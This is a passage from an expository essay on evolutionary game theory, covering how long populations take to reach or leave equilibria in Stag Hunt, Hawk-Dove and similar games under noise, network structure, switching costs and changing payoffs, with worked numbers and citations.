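The split has a radius of 16 and a coradius of 34, so Ellison's test is inconclusive for it, as it is for the other two equilibria. The general method, which Young's paper introduced to game theory, adds up the errors needed to lead the population from every other equilibrium to the one in question. The total is 44 for the split, 50 for all stag and 52 for all hare. The population spends nearly all its time in the equilibrium with the lowest total, which is the split. The average payoff there is 2.19, whereas all stag would give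 everyone 3. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) gives general conditions under which such a polarized state is the only stochastically stable one.

All these counts assume that people err equally often in every state. Norman reports an objection by James Bergin and Barton Lipman, who showed in 1996 that error rates that differ suitably between states can make any strict Nash equilibrium stochastically stable. For example, suppose that 10 people err with probability 0.05 when all hunt hare but only 0.05², or 0.0025, when all hunt stag. The population then takes about 123 million periods to leave all stag and about 12 million to leave all hare, so it spends 91% of its time hunting stag.

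The objection is weaker if error rates must differ for a plausible reason. People plausibly make fewer mistakes when they have more to lose. Someone who hunts hare by mistake when everyone else hunts stag loses 1, while someone who hunts stag by mistake when everyone else hunts hare loses 2. Mistakes would therefore be rarer at all hare, which would favour that equilibrium even more. Norman lists several models in which error rates differ for reasons of this type, and under certain conditions they also select the risk-dominant equilibrium.

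### When learning itself is noisy

Binmore and Samuelson object to the assumption that people always choose the best reply except when they make a mistake. Their agents are "muddlers", who occasionally review their strategy and abandon it if their latest payoff, which depends partly on luck, falls below an aspiration level. They then copy a randomly chosen member of the population, with a small chance of adopting the other strategy by mistake.

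A population of muddlers needs only one mutation to leave an equilibrium. After that, agents can copy either the mutant's strategy or the majority's, and a run of bad luck among the majority can carry the population out of the basin. In one example, there are 100 agents, the mutation rate is 0.001, and a population of best-repliers needs 33 simultaneous mutations to tip. The best-repliers take about 1.7 × 10⁷² periods to leave the equilibrium, while muddlers take about 3 × 10⁵. Halving a small mutation rate roughly doubles the wait for muddlers, but for best-repliers it multiplies the wait by 2³³, which is more than 8 billion.

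Noisy learning can also change which equilibrium the population ends up in. If enough best-repliers err at the same time, the population can leave a basin of attraction in a single step, so only the basin's width matters. A population of muddlers has to leave one person at a time against the pull of selection, so both the width and the strength of that pull matter.

Suppose a hare is worth 1.6 instead of 2, and a hunter who reviews a strategy abandons it with probability 1 − 0.3 × average payoff. All hare is still risk-dominant, since hare earns 1.6 against an even split and stag earns 1.5. Near all hare, a stray stag hunter is about 1.9 times as likely as a hare hunter to abandon their strategy. Near all stag, a stray hare hunter is 5.2 times as likely as a stag hunter to abandon theirs. A population of stag hunters is therefore harder to dislodge than a population of hare hunters, although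 its basin is slightly narrower.

Binmore and Samuelson's formula makes this comparison exact. It averages the logarithm of the probability of abandoning each strategy over all mixtures of the population, and the strategy with the lower average prevails. Here the averages are −0.74 for stag and −0.65 for hare, and a population of 100 spends over 10,000 times as long with everyone playing stag as with everyone playing hare. If a hare were worth 2, hare would prevail instead.

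The wait can still be very long. I estimate from their equations that the move from all hare to all stag in this example takes around 100 billion reviews per person when the mutation rate is 1 in 1,000.

The wait to leave the wrong equilibrium grows exponentially with population size, because noisy learners must make more moves against selection in a larger population. Noisy learning shortens this wait, but it is still long when the population is large.

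### Mixtures that chance eventually destroys

Chance can also end the coexistence of two strategies. In a Hawk-Dove population without mutation, selection keeps restoring the mixture, but a long enough run of luck eventually eliminates one strategy, which then cannot return. Binmore and Samuelson show that the prediction depends on which limit is taken first. If the mutation rate goes to zero first, everyone ends up playing the same strategy, which isn't an equilibrium. If the population size goes to infinity first, the population stays at the mixture. They consider the second model more useful.

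The waiting times support them for all but small populations. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring study a process in which one individual reproduces at each step, with probability proportional to its payoff, and its offspring replaces a randomly chosen individual. They calculate the fixation time, which is the average number of steps a single mutant's strategy needs to take over the population when it succeeds. In any game, this time is the same for both strategies, even when their chances of success differ greatly.

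In a population of N individuals, the fixation time grows in proportion to N ln N if the game has at least one pure ESS, and exponentially with N if the ESS is a mixture. If the strategies are equivalent, it is exactly N(N − 1). Counting N steps as a generation, their formulas give these approximate times for the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove games (with 2 added to every Hawk-Dove payoff, since payoffs cannot be negative in this model):

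| Game | Generations, 100 individuals | Generations, 200 individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 13 | 15 |
| Equivalent strategies | 99 | 199 |
| Hawk-Dove | 17,000 | 35 million |

The exponential growth may not appear in small populations. When one strategy's advantage over the other is slight at one end of the range, coexistence can end sooner than it would between equivalent strategies.

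A short fixation time does not mean a takeover is likely. A single defector in a large population of cooperators earns 3 to their 2, yet its strategy dies out by chance two times in three. Takeovers are far rarer in coordination games. A single hare hunter among 99 stag hunters has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of taking over, and in a population of 200 the chance is about 1 in 40 million. Because the few successful takeovers are quick, the time a population spends stuck at one equilibrium of a coordination game is taken up by failed ones, whereas a Hawk-Dove population spends its time near the mixture.

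With more than two strategies, a population can go through a fast stage and then a slow one. *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* considers strategies on either side of a Nash equilibrium. For example, three types of animal might escalate 20%, 40% and 80% of the time in a game whose equilibrium is 50%. One of the two milder types disappears first, after a time proportional to the population size. The remaining two types are on opposite sides of the equilibrium, and the 2026 analysis finds that such pairs coexist for a time that grows exponentially with the population size.

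### Coexistence with few games between updates

These long coexistence times depend on the assumption that individuals play many games before anyone reproduces or changes strategy, so that payoffs reflect the whole population. *Time Scales in Evolutionary Dynamics* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2006) instead limits the number of random pairs that play between reproduction events. It uses the Snowdrift game, which has the same structure as Hawk-Dove. Two cooperators earn 1 each, and two defectors earn 0.01 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector earns 1.8 and the cooperator earns 0.2. At equilibrium, about 19% of the population cooperates.

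A population of 100 with 100 pairings between reproduction events stays near the equilibrium for a long time, wherever it starts. With 10 pairings, it lingers at a lower share of cooperators. With 5, no mixture lasts long, and the population drifts towards all defectors.

The extreme case of a single pairing shows why. Only the two players who have just met have any payoff, so one of them reproduces. If they use the same strategy, that strategy reproduces whatever they earned. The payoffs matter only when a cooperator meets a defector, and then the defector reproduces with probability 1.8/2, or 90%. The low payoff defectors get from each other, which normally protects the cooperators, has no effect here, so defectors have an advantage in every mixture.

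Fast updating also moves the tipping point in coordination games. In Roca and colleagues' version of the Stag Hunt, stag hunting normally spreads if more than 49% of the population hunts stag. With fewer pairings between updates, stag hunting needs a larger share to spread, and with only one, the population moves towards all hare from any mixture. The effect is smaller but still present when individuals get half of their fitness from sources outside the game. If outside sources contribute about ten times as much as the game, reproduction is almost random. A model with the right payoffs can therefore have the wrong equilibria for a population that updates after only a few interactions.

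### False equilibria in networks

Many simulations place players on a network, where each plays with a few neighbours and sometimes copies one who is doing better. Researchers often run such a simulation for 10,000 generations, average the share of cooperators over the next 1,000 and report the result as stable. *Evolutionary Games on Networks* (Cheng, Mei and colleagues, 2023) examines how long these shares last.

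Cheng and colleagues simulated the Snowdrift game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game on square grids and on networks with a few highly connected players. With two strategies and no mutation, every run must eventually end with all cooperators or all defectors. For some payoffs this happened quickly. For others, the average share of cooperators over 1,000 runs stayed nearly constant for a long time before moving towards its final value. They call this plateau a quasi-equilibrium and conclude that many earlier studies mistook it for the final equilibrium.

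Small changes in payoffs could make the wait much longer. If ρ is the probability that a population at its quasi-equilibrium still has both strategies after the next step, the expected remaining wait is 1/(1 − ρ) steps. An increase in ρ from 0.99 to 0.9999 therefore lengthens the wait from 100 steps to 10,000. Cheng and colleagues calculated ρ exactly for grids of 9 and 16 players, and 1/(1 − ρ) closely matched the simulated times. A grid of 400 players has 2⁴⁰⁰ possible states, too many for the same calculation, so their claim that the wait jumps abruptly in very large networks is a conjecture based on simulations.

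The earlier studies' mistake is often harmless for forecasting. If a mixture lasts for a million generations, its share of cooperators is a much better prediction for generation 1,000 than the eventual extinction of one strategy. The mistake matters when someone applies the result to a smaller population, where the same mixture may collapse within a few hundred generations.

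## What makes the wait short?

In the earlier Stag Hunt, 100 people who normally play the best reply but err 5% of the time would take about 8 × 10¹⁸ periods to leave the state in which everyone hunts stag. That calculation assumes that everyone responds to the whole population, that people err equally often however much payoff they lose by erring, and that there is no penalty for switching strategies. Changing any one of these assumptions can shorten the wait enormously.

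### Small groups that switch and hold

In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) found that when people meet only a few neighbours, random experiments can plausibly move the population to the risk-dominant equilibrium within a realistic time. In large populations where anyone can meet anyone, he found that history largely determines what people play.

In the simplest local version, people sit around a circle and respond only to their two neighbours. Since hare does better than stag against an even split, it is the best reply for anyone with at least one hare-hunting neighbour. Two adjacent hare hunters therefore keep each other hunting hare, and the people next to them soon join in. A group of stag hunters is not stable in the same way, because the person at its edge has a hare-hunting neighbour and so prefers hare.

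Suppose everyone starts by hunting stag and people revise one at a time, in random order. When someone hunts hare by mistake, they will go back to stag at their next revision, but either neighbour will switch to hare if they revise first. The mistake therefore spreads about two times in three. Groups of hare hunters form all around the circle at once, and a circle twice as large starts twice as many of them, so the wait does not depend on the size of the population. With an error rate of 5%, half the population hunts hare after about 5 revisions per person. With an error rate of 0.1%, this takes about 32 revisions per person in a large population.

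Ellison's proof, as Ellison and colleagues summarise it, considers one small neighbourhood and assumes the worst case, in which nobody outside it ever plays the risk-dominant strategy. Even then, the neighbourhood will very probably have switched to that strategy after some fixed time. Outsiders who do play it can only speed up the switch, so the same time limit applies to every neighbourhood at once.

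The argument depends on neighbours having neighbours in common. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2012) explain that the argument also works on a grid, where the footholds are squares or rectangles of people. In a random network, where the contacts of nearby people hardly overlap, the wait grows exponentially with the number of people unless the new strategy is far better.

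### Noise that removes the wrong equilibrium

The wait can be short even when everyone responds to the whole population. In Kreindler and Young's game, two people who both use the old strategy earn 1 each, two who both use the new one earn 1 + α, and a mismatched pair earns nothing. If a share x of the population has adopted the new strategy, a person who revises chooses it with probability

f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(β(1 − (2 + α)x)))

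In the logit rule, the number β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs, so a lower β means more noise. When nobody has adopted the new strategy, people choose it with probability 1/(1 + e^β), called the initial error rate. The rule depends only on payoff differences, so it also covers the Stag Hunt, with hare as the "new" strategy and α = 1.

Under this rule, people make an error more often when it reduces their payoff less. With an initial error rate of 5%, they choose hare 11% of the time when a tenth of the population hunts hare, and 24% of the time when a fifth does. Under the constant error rate used earlier, they would choose it 5% of the time in both cases. The logit assumption has some experimental support. *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Maes and Nax in which subjects on networks deviated from the best reply less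 often when doing so lowered their payoff more.

In a large population, the share of adopters follows

dx/dt = f(x) − x

With little noise, this equation has three rest points: a stable one with few adopters, an unstable one in the middle, and a stable one with many adopters. As noise increases, the first two approach each other, merge and disappear. The population then moves from no adopters to a large majority without a lucky run of errors. In the Stag Hunt with an initial error rate of 5%, half the population hunts hare after about 13 revisions per person, and 99% after about 17.

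At the critical noise level, the curve f(x) just touches the line f(x) = x, so the two have the same height and the same slope. These two conditions give

β = ln((1 − x)/x) + 1/(1 − x) and α = 1/(βx(1 − x)) − 2

where x is the share of adopters at the point of contact. Solving them gives the smallest payoff gain for which the wait stays bounded:

| Initial error rate | Payoff gain α must exceed |
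|---|---|
| 1% | 615% |
| 2% | 290% |
| 5% | 74% |
| 10% | 5% |
| 12% or more | 0% |

Kreindler and Young prove that on one side of this boundary the wait is bounded however large the population is, and that on the other it grows exponentially with the population. With an initial error rate of 5% and a gain of 50%, which is too small for a short wait, the share of adopters quickly rises to about 10% and stops there. It can then pass 25% only by chance. In an approximation for large populations, the wait is about 7,000 revisions per person for 500 people, 1.8 million for 1,000 and 135 billion for 2,000.

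Just above the threshold, the population moves slowly through the place where the two rest points used to be, which is the ghost effect described earlier. At the same error rate, half the population adopts after 4.6 revisions per person if the gain is 200%, 13 if it is 100%, 30 if it is 80%, and 80 if it is 75%. Kreindler and Young prove that the wait grows in inverse proportion to the square root of the distance from the threshold. For an initial error rate of about 5%, they give a typical wait of 20 to 50 revisions per person and note that Ellison's simulations of local interaction produced similar figures.

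Limited information makes fast change easier. If people see only a random sample of k others, and α is greater than k − 2, a single adopter in the sample is enough to make the new strategy the best reply. The wait is then bounded at any positive noise level. For example, if Stag Hunt players each see two random people and err 5% of the time, however much payoff the error loses them, half of them hunt hare after 3.3 revisions per person. Some errors are still necessary, because without them nobody in a population of stag hunters would ever see a hare hunter.

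These results also don't require people to make mistakes. Kreindler and Young show that a population behaves the same way if its members have suitably distributed fixed preferences for one strategy or the other. The people who like hunting hare start the change.

A short wait can leave the population worse off. In the Stag Hunt, people move quickly from an equilibrium where everyone earns 3 to one where they earn about 2. Other learning rules can lead quickly to the best outcome. For coordination problems with a single best outcome, *Fast and Scalable Global Convergence in Single-Optimum Decentralized Coordination Problems* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Rodríguez, 2022) proves that adding some noise to a simple rule based on experienced payoffs can produce efficient results in little time.

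### A test for fast convergence

Convergence counts as fast if a population reaches the predicted set of states quickly and leaves it slowly. Ellison and colleagues check that it arrives quickly by looking for a Lyapunov function, a number V that measures how far the population still has to go. If V falls on average by at least c per period whenever the population is outside the set, the expected wait is at most the starting value of V divided by c.

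In the Stag Hunt with logit choice and an initial error rate of 5%, V can be one half minus the share of hare hunters. The share rises most slowly, by 1.19 percentage points per period, when about 12% of the population hunts hare. It therefore reaches one half within about 42 periods (50/1.19) on average. The actual time is about 13 periods, because the share rises faster everywhere else.

The population leaves the set slowly if revisions just outside the set move the population back towards it on average and no single revision can change much. A large population can then get away from the set only through a long series of revisions against this average movement, which becomes less likely as the population grows.

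Finding a suitable V is the difficult part. On Ellison's circle, the share of hare hunters doesn't work. If they form one block that covers more than half of the circle, errors inside the block outnumber those outside, and the share falls slightly. The number of people for whom hare is the best reply rises in that state, but stays constant on average when the pattern stag, hare, stag repeats around the circle. Ellison and colleagues show that a weighted sum of the two measures works.

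The test also applies to a case that earlier methods could not handle. Each person responds to two neighbours on a circle and two people drawn at random from the whole population, and the risk-dominant strategy is the best reply if at least two of the four play it. Without errors, small groups of adopters shrink from the edges, because a person at the edge has only one neighbour in the group and rarely meets another adopter at random. If the error rate ε is above 6.5%, however, the population converges fast to states where more than 1 − 1.5ε of people play the risk-dominant strategy. At an error rate of 7%, that threshold is just under 90%.

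### Independent and shared shocks

Noise does not always shorten the wait. Arieli and Young (2016), in *Stochastic learning dynamics and speed of convergence in population games*, study weakly acyclic games, in which from every state some chain of individual improvements leads to an equilibrium. These include coordination games and games that players can solve by eliminating dominated strategies. Arieli and Young find that when separate random shocks affect each person's choices, the time to come close to equilibrium can grow exponentially with the population, even if the payoffs are very simple.

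In a large population, independent shocks largely cancel out, so the population closely follows its average path. If that path stalls or loops, the population can stay there for a very long time even though a chain of improvements leads out, because many people would have to start along that chain at about the same time by chance. Kreindler and Young's shocks are also independent, but above the critical level they shorten the wait by changing the average path itself, so that it no longer stops near the old equilibrium.

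Arieli and Young make convergence fast again by adding shocks that affect many people at once, such as news that everyone hears. If people's responses are sufficiently correlated, one bound on the convergence time holds for all sufficiently large populations. The bound depends on the number of strategies, the length of the chains of improvement, how much one player can affect the payoffs of others, and how close to equilibrium the population has to come.

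### When the network is unknown

Clusters of people who mainly interact with each other speed up the spread of a new strategy, and long-distance links can slow it down. According to Kreindler and Young, Montanari and Saberi (2010) found that the wait grows as the proportion of distant links increases in small-world networks, where most links are local. Diseases, by contrast, spread faster when people are well connected, because one contact is enough to pass on an infection, while someone choosing a strategy in a coordination game also considers the contacts who have not adopted it.

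*On the Impact of Global Information on Diffusion of Innovations* finds that even a little information about the whole population can make adoption of a new technology take exponentially long. This happens on any network once the amount of global information exceeds a constant divided by the number of users, unless the new technology is much better than the old one.

Montanari and Saberi study the limit as noise goes to zero. In that limit, the wait on some networks does not depend on population size, but it is still extremely long because even the first person takes a very long time to switch. Ellison, like Kreindler and Young, instead holds noise at a small fixed level, which is why the waits they find are also short in absolute terms.

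Researchers rarely know the exact network, and real networks keep changing, so Kreindler and Young look for a limit on the wait that holds for every fixed network. Adoption can be slow if some people are surrounded by adopters while others see exactly the share of adopters at which they are least responsive. To allow for the worst distribution of adopters, Kreindler and Young draw the highest straight line that never rises above the curve f(x) and meets it at x = 1. If this line exceeds one half by μ at x = 1/2, adoption rises on average until at least half the population has adopted, whatever the network. The expected wait is less than 0.42/μ if everyone has the same number of contacts and less than 1/μ otherwise.

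Guaranteeing a short wait on any network requires only slightly more favourable conditions than guaranteeing one in a fully mixed population. At an initial error rate of 5%, a payoff gain of 83% is enough for any network, compared with 74% under full mixing. In Kreindler and Young's example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one. If people reconsider once a week and initially choose the best reply nine times out of ten, the model predicts wide adoption in less than seven months on any network.

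When people have different numbers of contacts, the 1/μ limit counts each adopter in proportion to their contacts. In a star-shaped network, where everyone is linked only to one central person, that person's adoption alone counts as half. Arieli and colleagues derive a limit for the unweighted share of adopters, which also covers one-way influence and networks that change over time. It is

(7.2/L) × (1 + ln(p/(p − q)))

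where q is the target share, L is the height of the straight line at x = 0, and p is the share at which the line crosses f(x) = x. The target must be below p. In the Stag Hunt with an initial error rate of 5%, μ is about 0.0055, L is about 0.0138 and p is about 83%, which gives these results:

| Who responds to whom | Revisions per person until half hunt hare |
|---|---|
| Everyone to the whole population | About 13 |
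| Fixed network, equal numbers of contacts | At most 76 |
| Any fixed network, adopters weighted by contacts | At most 181 |
| Any network, even a changing one | At most about 1,000 |

The last three rows are upper limits that hold even for the least favourable network, so a typical network may be much faster. The limit in the last row would often be too loose to be useful in practice. If people revised once a week, it would guarantee a majority only within about 19 years.

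None of these limits applies if the straight line starts below zero, which happens when the new strategy's advantage or the noise is too small. Some networks may still reach equilibrium quickly in that case, depending on their structure.

### Costs that help change along

Norman (2007), in *Rapid Evolution under Inertia*, shows that switching costs can speed up a population's evolution, though they seem likely to slow it down. People who have changed strategy by mistake may not find it worth paying the cost to change back. Errors can then accumulate, which allows the step-by-step change described earlier.

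Suppose 100 people play the Stag Hunt, everyone revises in each period, and switching costs 0.5. If 17 people hunt hare by mistake, each would gain only 0.49 by returning to stag, less than the switching cost, so they stay with hare. The 83 stag hunters have no reason to switch either. From then on, individual errors are enough to move the population. Since most people still hunt stag, most errors are switches to hare, and the share of hare hunters drifts towards one half. Once 51 people hunt hare, the remaining stag hunters would each gain more than 0.5 by switching, so they all switch.

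The only improbable event on this route is the first, in which 17 people err in the same period. With an error rate of 5%, this first happens after about 110,000 periods on average, compared with 8 × 10¹⁸ when switching is free and 34 people have to err together. The population can also leave all hare more easily, but that still takes 50 simultaneous errors, so it stays there for an extremely long time.

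Norman proves that, for a class of games that includes pure coordination games, switching costs never raise the order of magnitude of the wait as errors become rare, and that they lower it once they exceed a small threshold. The proof assumes that switching costs don't affect how often people err. If higher switching costs make people err less often, the effect is weaker, but Norman finds that the wait is still shorter as long as the error rate does not fall too sharply. In the example, even a wait of 110,000 periods would be too long for most purposes, so switching costs help less than local interaction or logit noise.

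### Speed against precision

As in the earlier calculations with a constant error rate, less noise makes the prediction sharper but the wait longer. In a fully mixed Stag Hunt population of 1,000 that starts with everyone hunting stag, the logit rule gives approximately these results:

| Initial error rate | Revisions per person until half hunt hare | Share hunting hare after settling |
|---|---|---|
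| 2% | More than 10³¹ | 99.96% |
| 5% | 13 | 99.7% |
| 10% | 4.3 | 98.7% |
| 20% | 2.9 | 92% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 74% |

Raising the noise from 2% to 5% greatly shortens the wait and barely reduces precision. Raising it from 20% to 30% saves almost no time, and by then a quarter of the population is hunting stag. Kreindler and Young therefore describe selection as sharp and fast when noise is fairly small but not extremely small.

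How good this compromise is depends on the payoff gain. If the new strategy is only 10% better than the old one, an initial error rate of 5% is far too low to keep the wait from growing exponentially with population size. Raising the error rate to 10% shortens the wait to about 31 revisions per person, but only about 85% of the population ends up using the better strategy.

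## What happens when the game changes before the population settles?

The waiting times so far assume that payoffs stay the same. But payoffs change when prices move, technologies improve or AI developers rewrite training targets. If payoffs change much more slowly than the population adjusts, the population can stay close to the current equilibrium. If they change much faster, it responds to their average. If the two speeds are similar, it may do neither.

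### Following a moving equilibrium

Suppose that a trait moves towards its optimum at a rate of k times the remaining distance, while the optimum itself moves away at speed v. The lag L between them follows

dL/dt = v − kL

The lag L grows until the trait's speed, kL, equals the optimum's speed, v, and then stays at v/k. The optimum travels this distance in 1/k units of time, so from then on the trait is where the optimum was 1/k units earlier.

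In the earlier Hawk-Dove game, k is 0.5 when half the population escalates at equilibrium. If injuries become less harmful, so that the equilibrium share of escalators rises by 1 percentage point per unit of time, the population soon lags the equilibrium by about 2 points. The pull towards equilibrium weakens as injuries become less harmful, so the lag grows to more than 5 points by the time the equilibrium share reaches 90%.

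Biologists use the same formula for traits such as body size. *Eco‐evolutionary community turnover following environmental change* restates Lynch and Lande's version, in which k is the genetic variance divided by a measure of how weakly selection penalises deviations from the optimum. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, explain that a well-adapted population hardly responds at first when its optimum starts to move, because selection near the optimum is weak. As the lag grows, selection strengthens until the trait moves as fast as the optimum.

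A population that trails a moving optimum by a constant distance can still go extinct. If the average individual at that distance leaves too few offspring, the population shrinks and loses genetic variation, which slows its evolution further. Kopp and Matuszewski conclude that populations can rarely sustain genetic change of more than about 0.1 standard deviations of the trait per generation.

Research on learning gives similar results for games with many players. *Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) studies strongly monotone games, in which payoffs always pull players back towards a single equilibrium. It bounds the average distance from equilibrium by how much the game varies. If the game eventually stops changing, play converges to the final equilibrium, even when players observe their payoffs with noise. *Convergence Analysis of the Best Response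 Algorithm for Time-Varying Games* (2023) finds that the total tracking error depends mainly on the total distance the equilibrium moves. The average error therefore vanishes if this distance grows more slowly than time. If the equilibrium keeps moving at a constant speed, the distance grows in proportion to time, and the lag of v/k keeps the average error from vanishing.

A population that circles its equilibrium can also follow slow changes in the game, but only on average. According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), if payoffs change slowly enough and no strategy disappears, the average mix of strategies under the replicator equation matches the current equilibrium.

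### An advantage that keeps reversing

Suppose one strategy has an advantage of 0.1 per generation for 20 generations, then an equal disadvantage for the next 20, and this cycle repeats. If the strategy starts at 50%, its log-odds rise by 0.1 × 20 = 2 before the first reversal. Its odds reach e², or about 7.4, a share of about 88%. It then falls back to 50% over the next 20 generations. At every moment the only stable equilibrium is for everyone to use the currently better strategy, but the population never reaches it.

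The order of the periods matters too. If the strategy starts with a disadvantage, its share moves between 12% and 50% instead. Its average advantage is zero in both cases, so we cannot predict from the average payoffs which strategy will be in the majority.

Slower reversals raise the peak, but without mutation they don't make the population follow the equilibrium. With 100 generations between reversals, the strategy climbs to 99.995%. Its rival is then so rare that it needs all of the next 100 generations to get back to 50%, and at that point the advantage reverses again. If mutation keeps each strategy's share above 1%, the rival has less ground to make up, and takes 92 generations to go from 1% to 99%:

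| Generations between reversals | Highest share without mutation | Fraction of time the better strategy has at least 99%, with mutation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | 0% |
| 20 | 88% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 8% |
| 200 | Over 99.999% | 54% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.999% | 91% |

In a finite population without mutation, the rarer strategy may disappear altogether, so selection has no variation to act on when conditions change. Mehta and colleagues prove that this loss can lead to extinction in a model where the environment switches at random between several states. Each state has its own fitness values, and every type of individual dies out in at least one of them. Without mutation, the population is certain to go extinct. Fast convergence makes it vulnerable, because sooner or later one state lasts long enough for selection to leave a single type, and the environment later switches to a state in which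 that type cannot survive. Mutation gives the population a positive probability of surviving forever.

### Responding to the average

When payoffs alternate very quickly, the population barely moves before they change again, so only their average matters. The result can be an equilibrium that neither game has alone. Let x be the share of strategy A, and suppose that A's advantage over B is 1 − 0.8x in one game and −0.2 − 0.8x in the other. A always does better in the first game and B in the second. The average advantage is 0.4 − 0.8x, which is positive when A is rare and negative when it is common. If the games alternate every 0.1 units of time, the population settles close to an even mixture, and each game shifts it by only about 1.5 percentage points before the next begins. If each game lasts a very long time and mutation keeps both strategies available, the population instead swings between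 nearly all A and nearly all B.

*A loser in both environments can survive by switching between them* (2026) describes a similar effect in a predator-prey model. Suppose a rich habitat supports 2 units of prey but predators need 2.2 to survive there, and a poor habitat supports 0.5 but they need 0.6. The predators would die out in either habitat alone. If the habitats alternate rapidly, the predators need 1.4 units, the average of the two requirements. If prey multiply at a rate of 8 in the rich habitat and 0.5 in the poor one, their numbers adjust much faster in the rich habitat and stay closer to its level. The model then gives a prey level of 1.7, which is enough for the predators to survive.

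When the environment changes at intermediate speeds, average fitness can mispredict which mutation will take over. *Rapid evolution can select for fitness tradeoffs in fluctuating environments* (McEnany and Good, 2026) compares two kinds of mutation in a large population that alternates between two environments. Generalm mutations have the same benefit in both environments, while specialist mutations have a larger benefit in one than in the other. In simulations where many mutations compete at once, a specialist could be 10 to 100 times as likely to take over as a generalist with the same average fitness.

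The specialists' good periods have a lasting effect. A mutation that spreads quickly soon has many carriers, and some of them acquire further beneficial mutations while the rest of the population has had little time to improve. The lead from these extra mutations continues to grow after conditions have turned. For rare specialists, McEnany and Good estimate that the logarithm of their relative chance of success is

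Δs × τ/2 − ln(Δs × τ)

where Δs is how far a specialist's fitness rises above and falls below its average, and τ is the time spent in each environment. If Δs × τ is 10, specialists are about 15 times as likely to succeed. The estimate applies when Δs × τ is well above 1 but the environment still changes many times before a mutation can take over.

A yeast experiment in *Adaptation is influenced by the complexity of environmental change during evolution* supports the view that timing affects the outcome as well as the speed. The yeast switched between a medium with glucose and an antifungal drug and one with other nutrients and no drug. The switching rate influenced how fast it adapted, and random switching tended to favour generalists. *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments* (2026) notes that exact theoretical results are generally hard to obtain when the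 environment and the population change on similar timescales, and uses simulations and an approximation instead.

### Change that is too fast to follow

If an equilibrium moves too fast, a population can permanently leave its basin of attraction, even though the equilibrium remains stable throughout. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (2019) distinguishes it from tipping caused by noise or by the disappearance of the equilibrium.

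The earlier Stag Hunt population, which started with 67% hunting stag, turned back towards hare when a hare's value jumped from 2 to 2.4, although all stag remained stable. If the value instead rises steadily to 2.4 from the start, the outcome depends on how long the rise takes, because the share of stag hunters at first grows by just 0.22 percentage points per unit of time. If the rise takes less than about 60 units of time, the tipping point moves above the share of stag hunters, and everyone ends up hunting hare. If it takes longer, the share stays above the tipping point and the population reaches all stag, even though the final payoffs are the same.

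A population that has already settled can also tip. Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, show this with the equation

dx/dt = (x + λ)² − μ

where μ is positive and λ increases at a constant speed r. For any fixed λ there is a stable rest state at −λ − √μ and an unstable one at −λ + √μ. As λ increases, both move downwards at speed r and stay the same distance apart. If we write y for x + λ, the equation becomes

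dy/dt = y² − μ + r

When r is less than μ, this equation has a stable rest state, so x follows its moving equilibrium at a constant distance. When r is greater than μ, there is no such state, and x fails to keep up with the equilibrium wherever it starts.

In this example, x escapes once r exceeds μ, a quarter of the critical speed that the formula v/k gives. Near the stable state k is 2√μ, and the unstable state is 2√μ away, so by the formula the lag reaches the unstable state only when r is 4μ. The formula overestimates the critical speed because the pull back to equilibrium weakens as the lag grows. The equation for y is the same one that produced a ghost earlier. With μ = 1 and r = 1.01, a population that starts at equilibrium takes about 30 units of time to escape, and for most of that time it appears to follow the equilibrium at a steady distance.

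Rate-induced tipping can occur even when conditions seem to change slowly. Vanselow, Wieczorek and Feudel (2019), in *When very slow is too fast*, found it in a standard predator-prey model whose habitat deteriorates more slowly than the model's slowest process. The prey collapse, but in the model they can later recover from unrealistically low numbers. Hennessy, Popović and Sattar (2026), in *A minimal model for rate-induced tipping to extinction*, therefore add a threshold below which the prey die out.

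In one of their examples, the number of prey the habitat can support falls from about 1.4 to 1.05 times the number predators need to sustain themselves. Predators and prey could coexist stably at every capacity in this range, though with fewer predators at lower capacities. But predator numbers fall slowly, so when the habitat deteriorates quickly, there are too many predators for the remaining prey. The prey decline until they can no longer replace their losses, and both species die out. Assuming prey respond much faster than predators, the calculated threshold for survival is a decline lasting about 12 average predator lifetimes. Both species survive when the decline takes 23 lifetimes but die out when it takes 8.

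Slowing the change does not always help. *Rate-induced tipping in complex high-dimensional ecological networks* (2023) considers many possible starting points instead of one and finds that avoiding tipping may require reducing the rate of change almost to zero.

### When changing payoffs speed up selection

When players think ahead, changing payoffs can instead bring a population to one equilibrium very quickly. Burdzy, Frankel and Pauzner (2001), in *Fast Equilibrium Selection by Rational Players Living in a Changing World*, study a coordination game in which payoffs follow a random walk and each player can change action only at random moments. They prove that, as these moments become very frequent, everyone switches at the first opportunity to whichever action is currently risk-dominant.

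Suppose the value h of a hare in the Stag Hunt drifts at random. When h is above 3, hunting hare is better whatever others do. A player who revises their choice when h is just below 3 knows that h may well pass 3 before they can revise again, and that others would then choose hare. Hare is therefore also better just below 3. The same reasoning then applies at slightly lower values, and so on. A similar argument works upwards from zero, because stag is always better when h is below zero.

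The two chains meet at h = 1.5, where hare and stag do equally well against an even split. To see why, consider a player who is exactly indifferent when a share X of the population hunts stag. On average, half of the people this player will meet before revising again have already chosen, and X of them hunt stag. The other half have yet to choose. The population is about to move one way or the other, and it moves towards stag with probability 1 − X, because the more hare hunters there are to convert, the faster a move towards stag gathers pace. The expected share of stag hunters among future partners is therefore

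½X + ½(1 − X) = ½

whatever X is. So if a hare is worth 2, people switch to hare at their first opportunity, even if everyone else currently hunts stag. With one opportunity per person per unit of time on average, fewer than 1% still hunt stag after 4.6 units. In the earlier model with best replies and independent errors, a population of 100 would practically never leave that state.

This result depends on several assumptions:

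- Players look ahead, expect others to do the same, and can see the current payoffs and what the population is doing.
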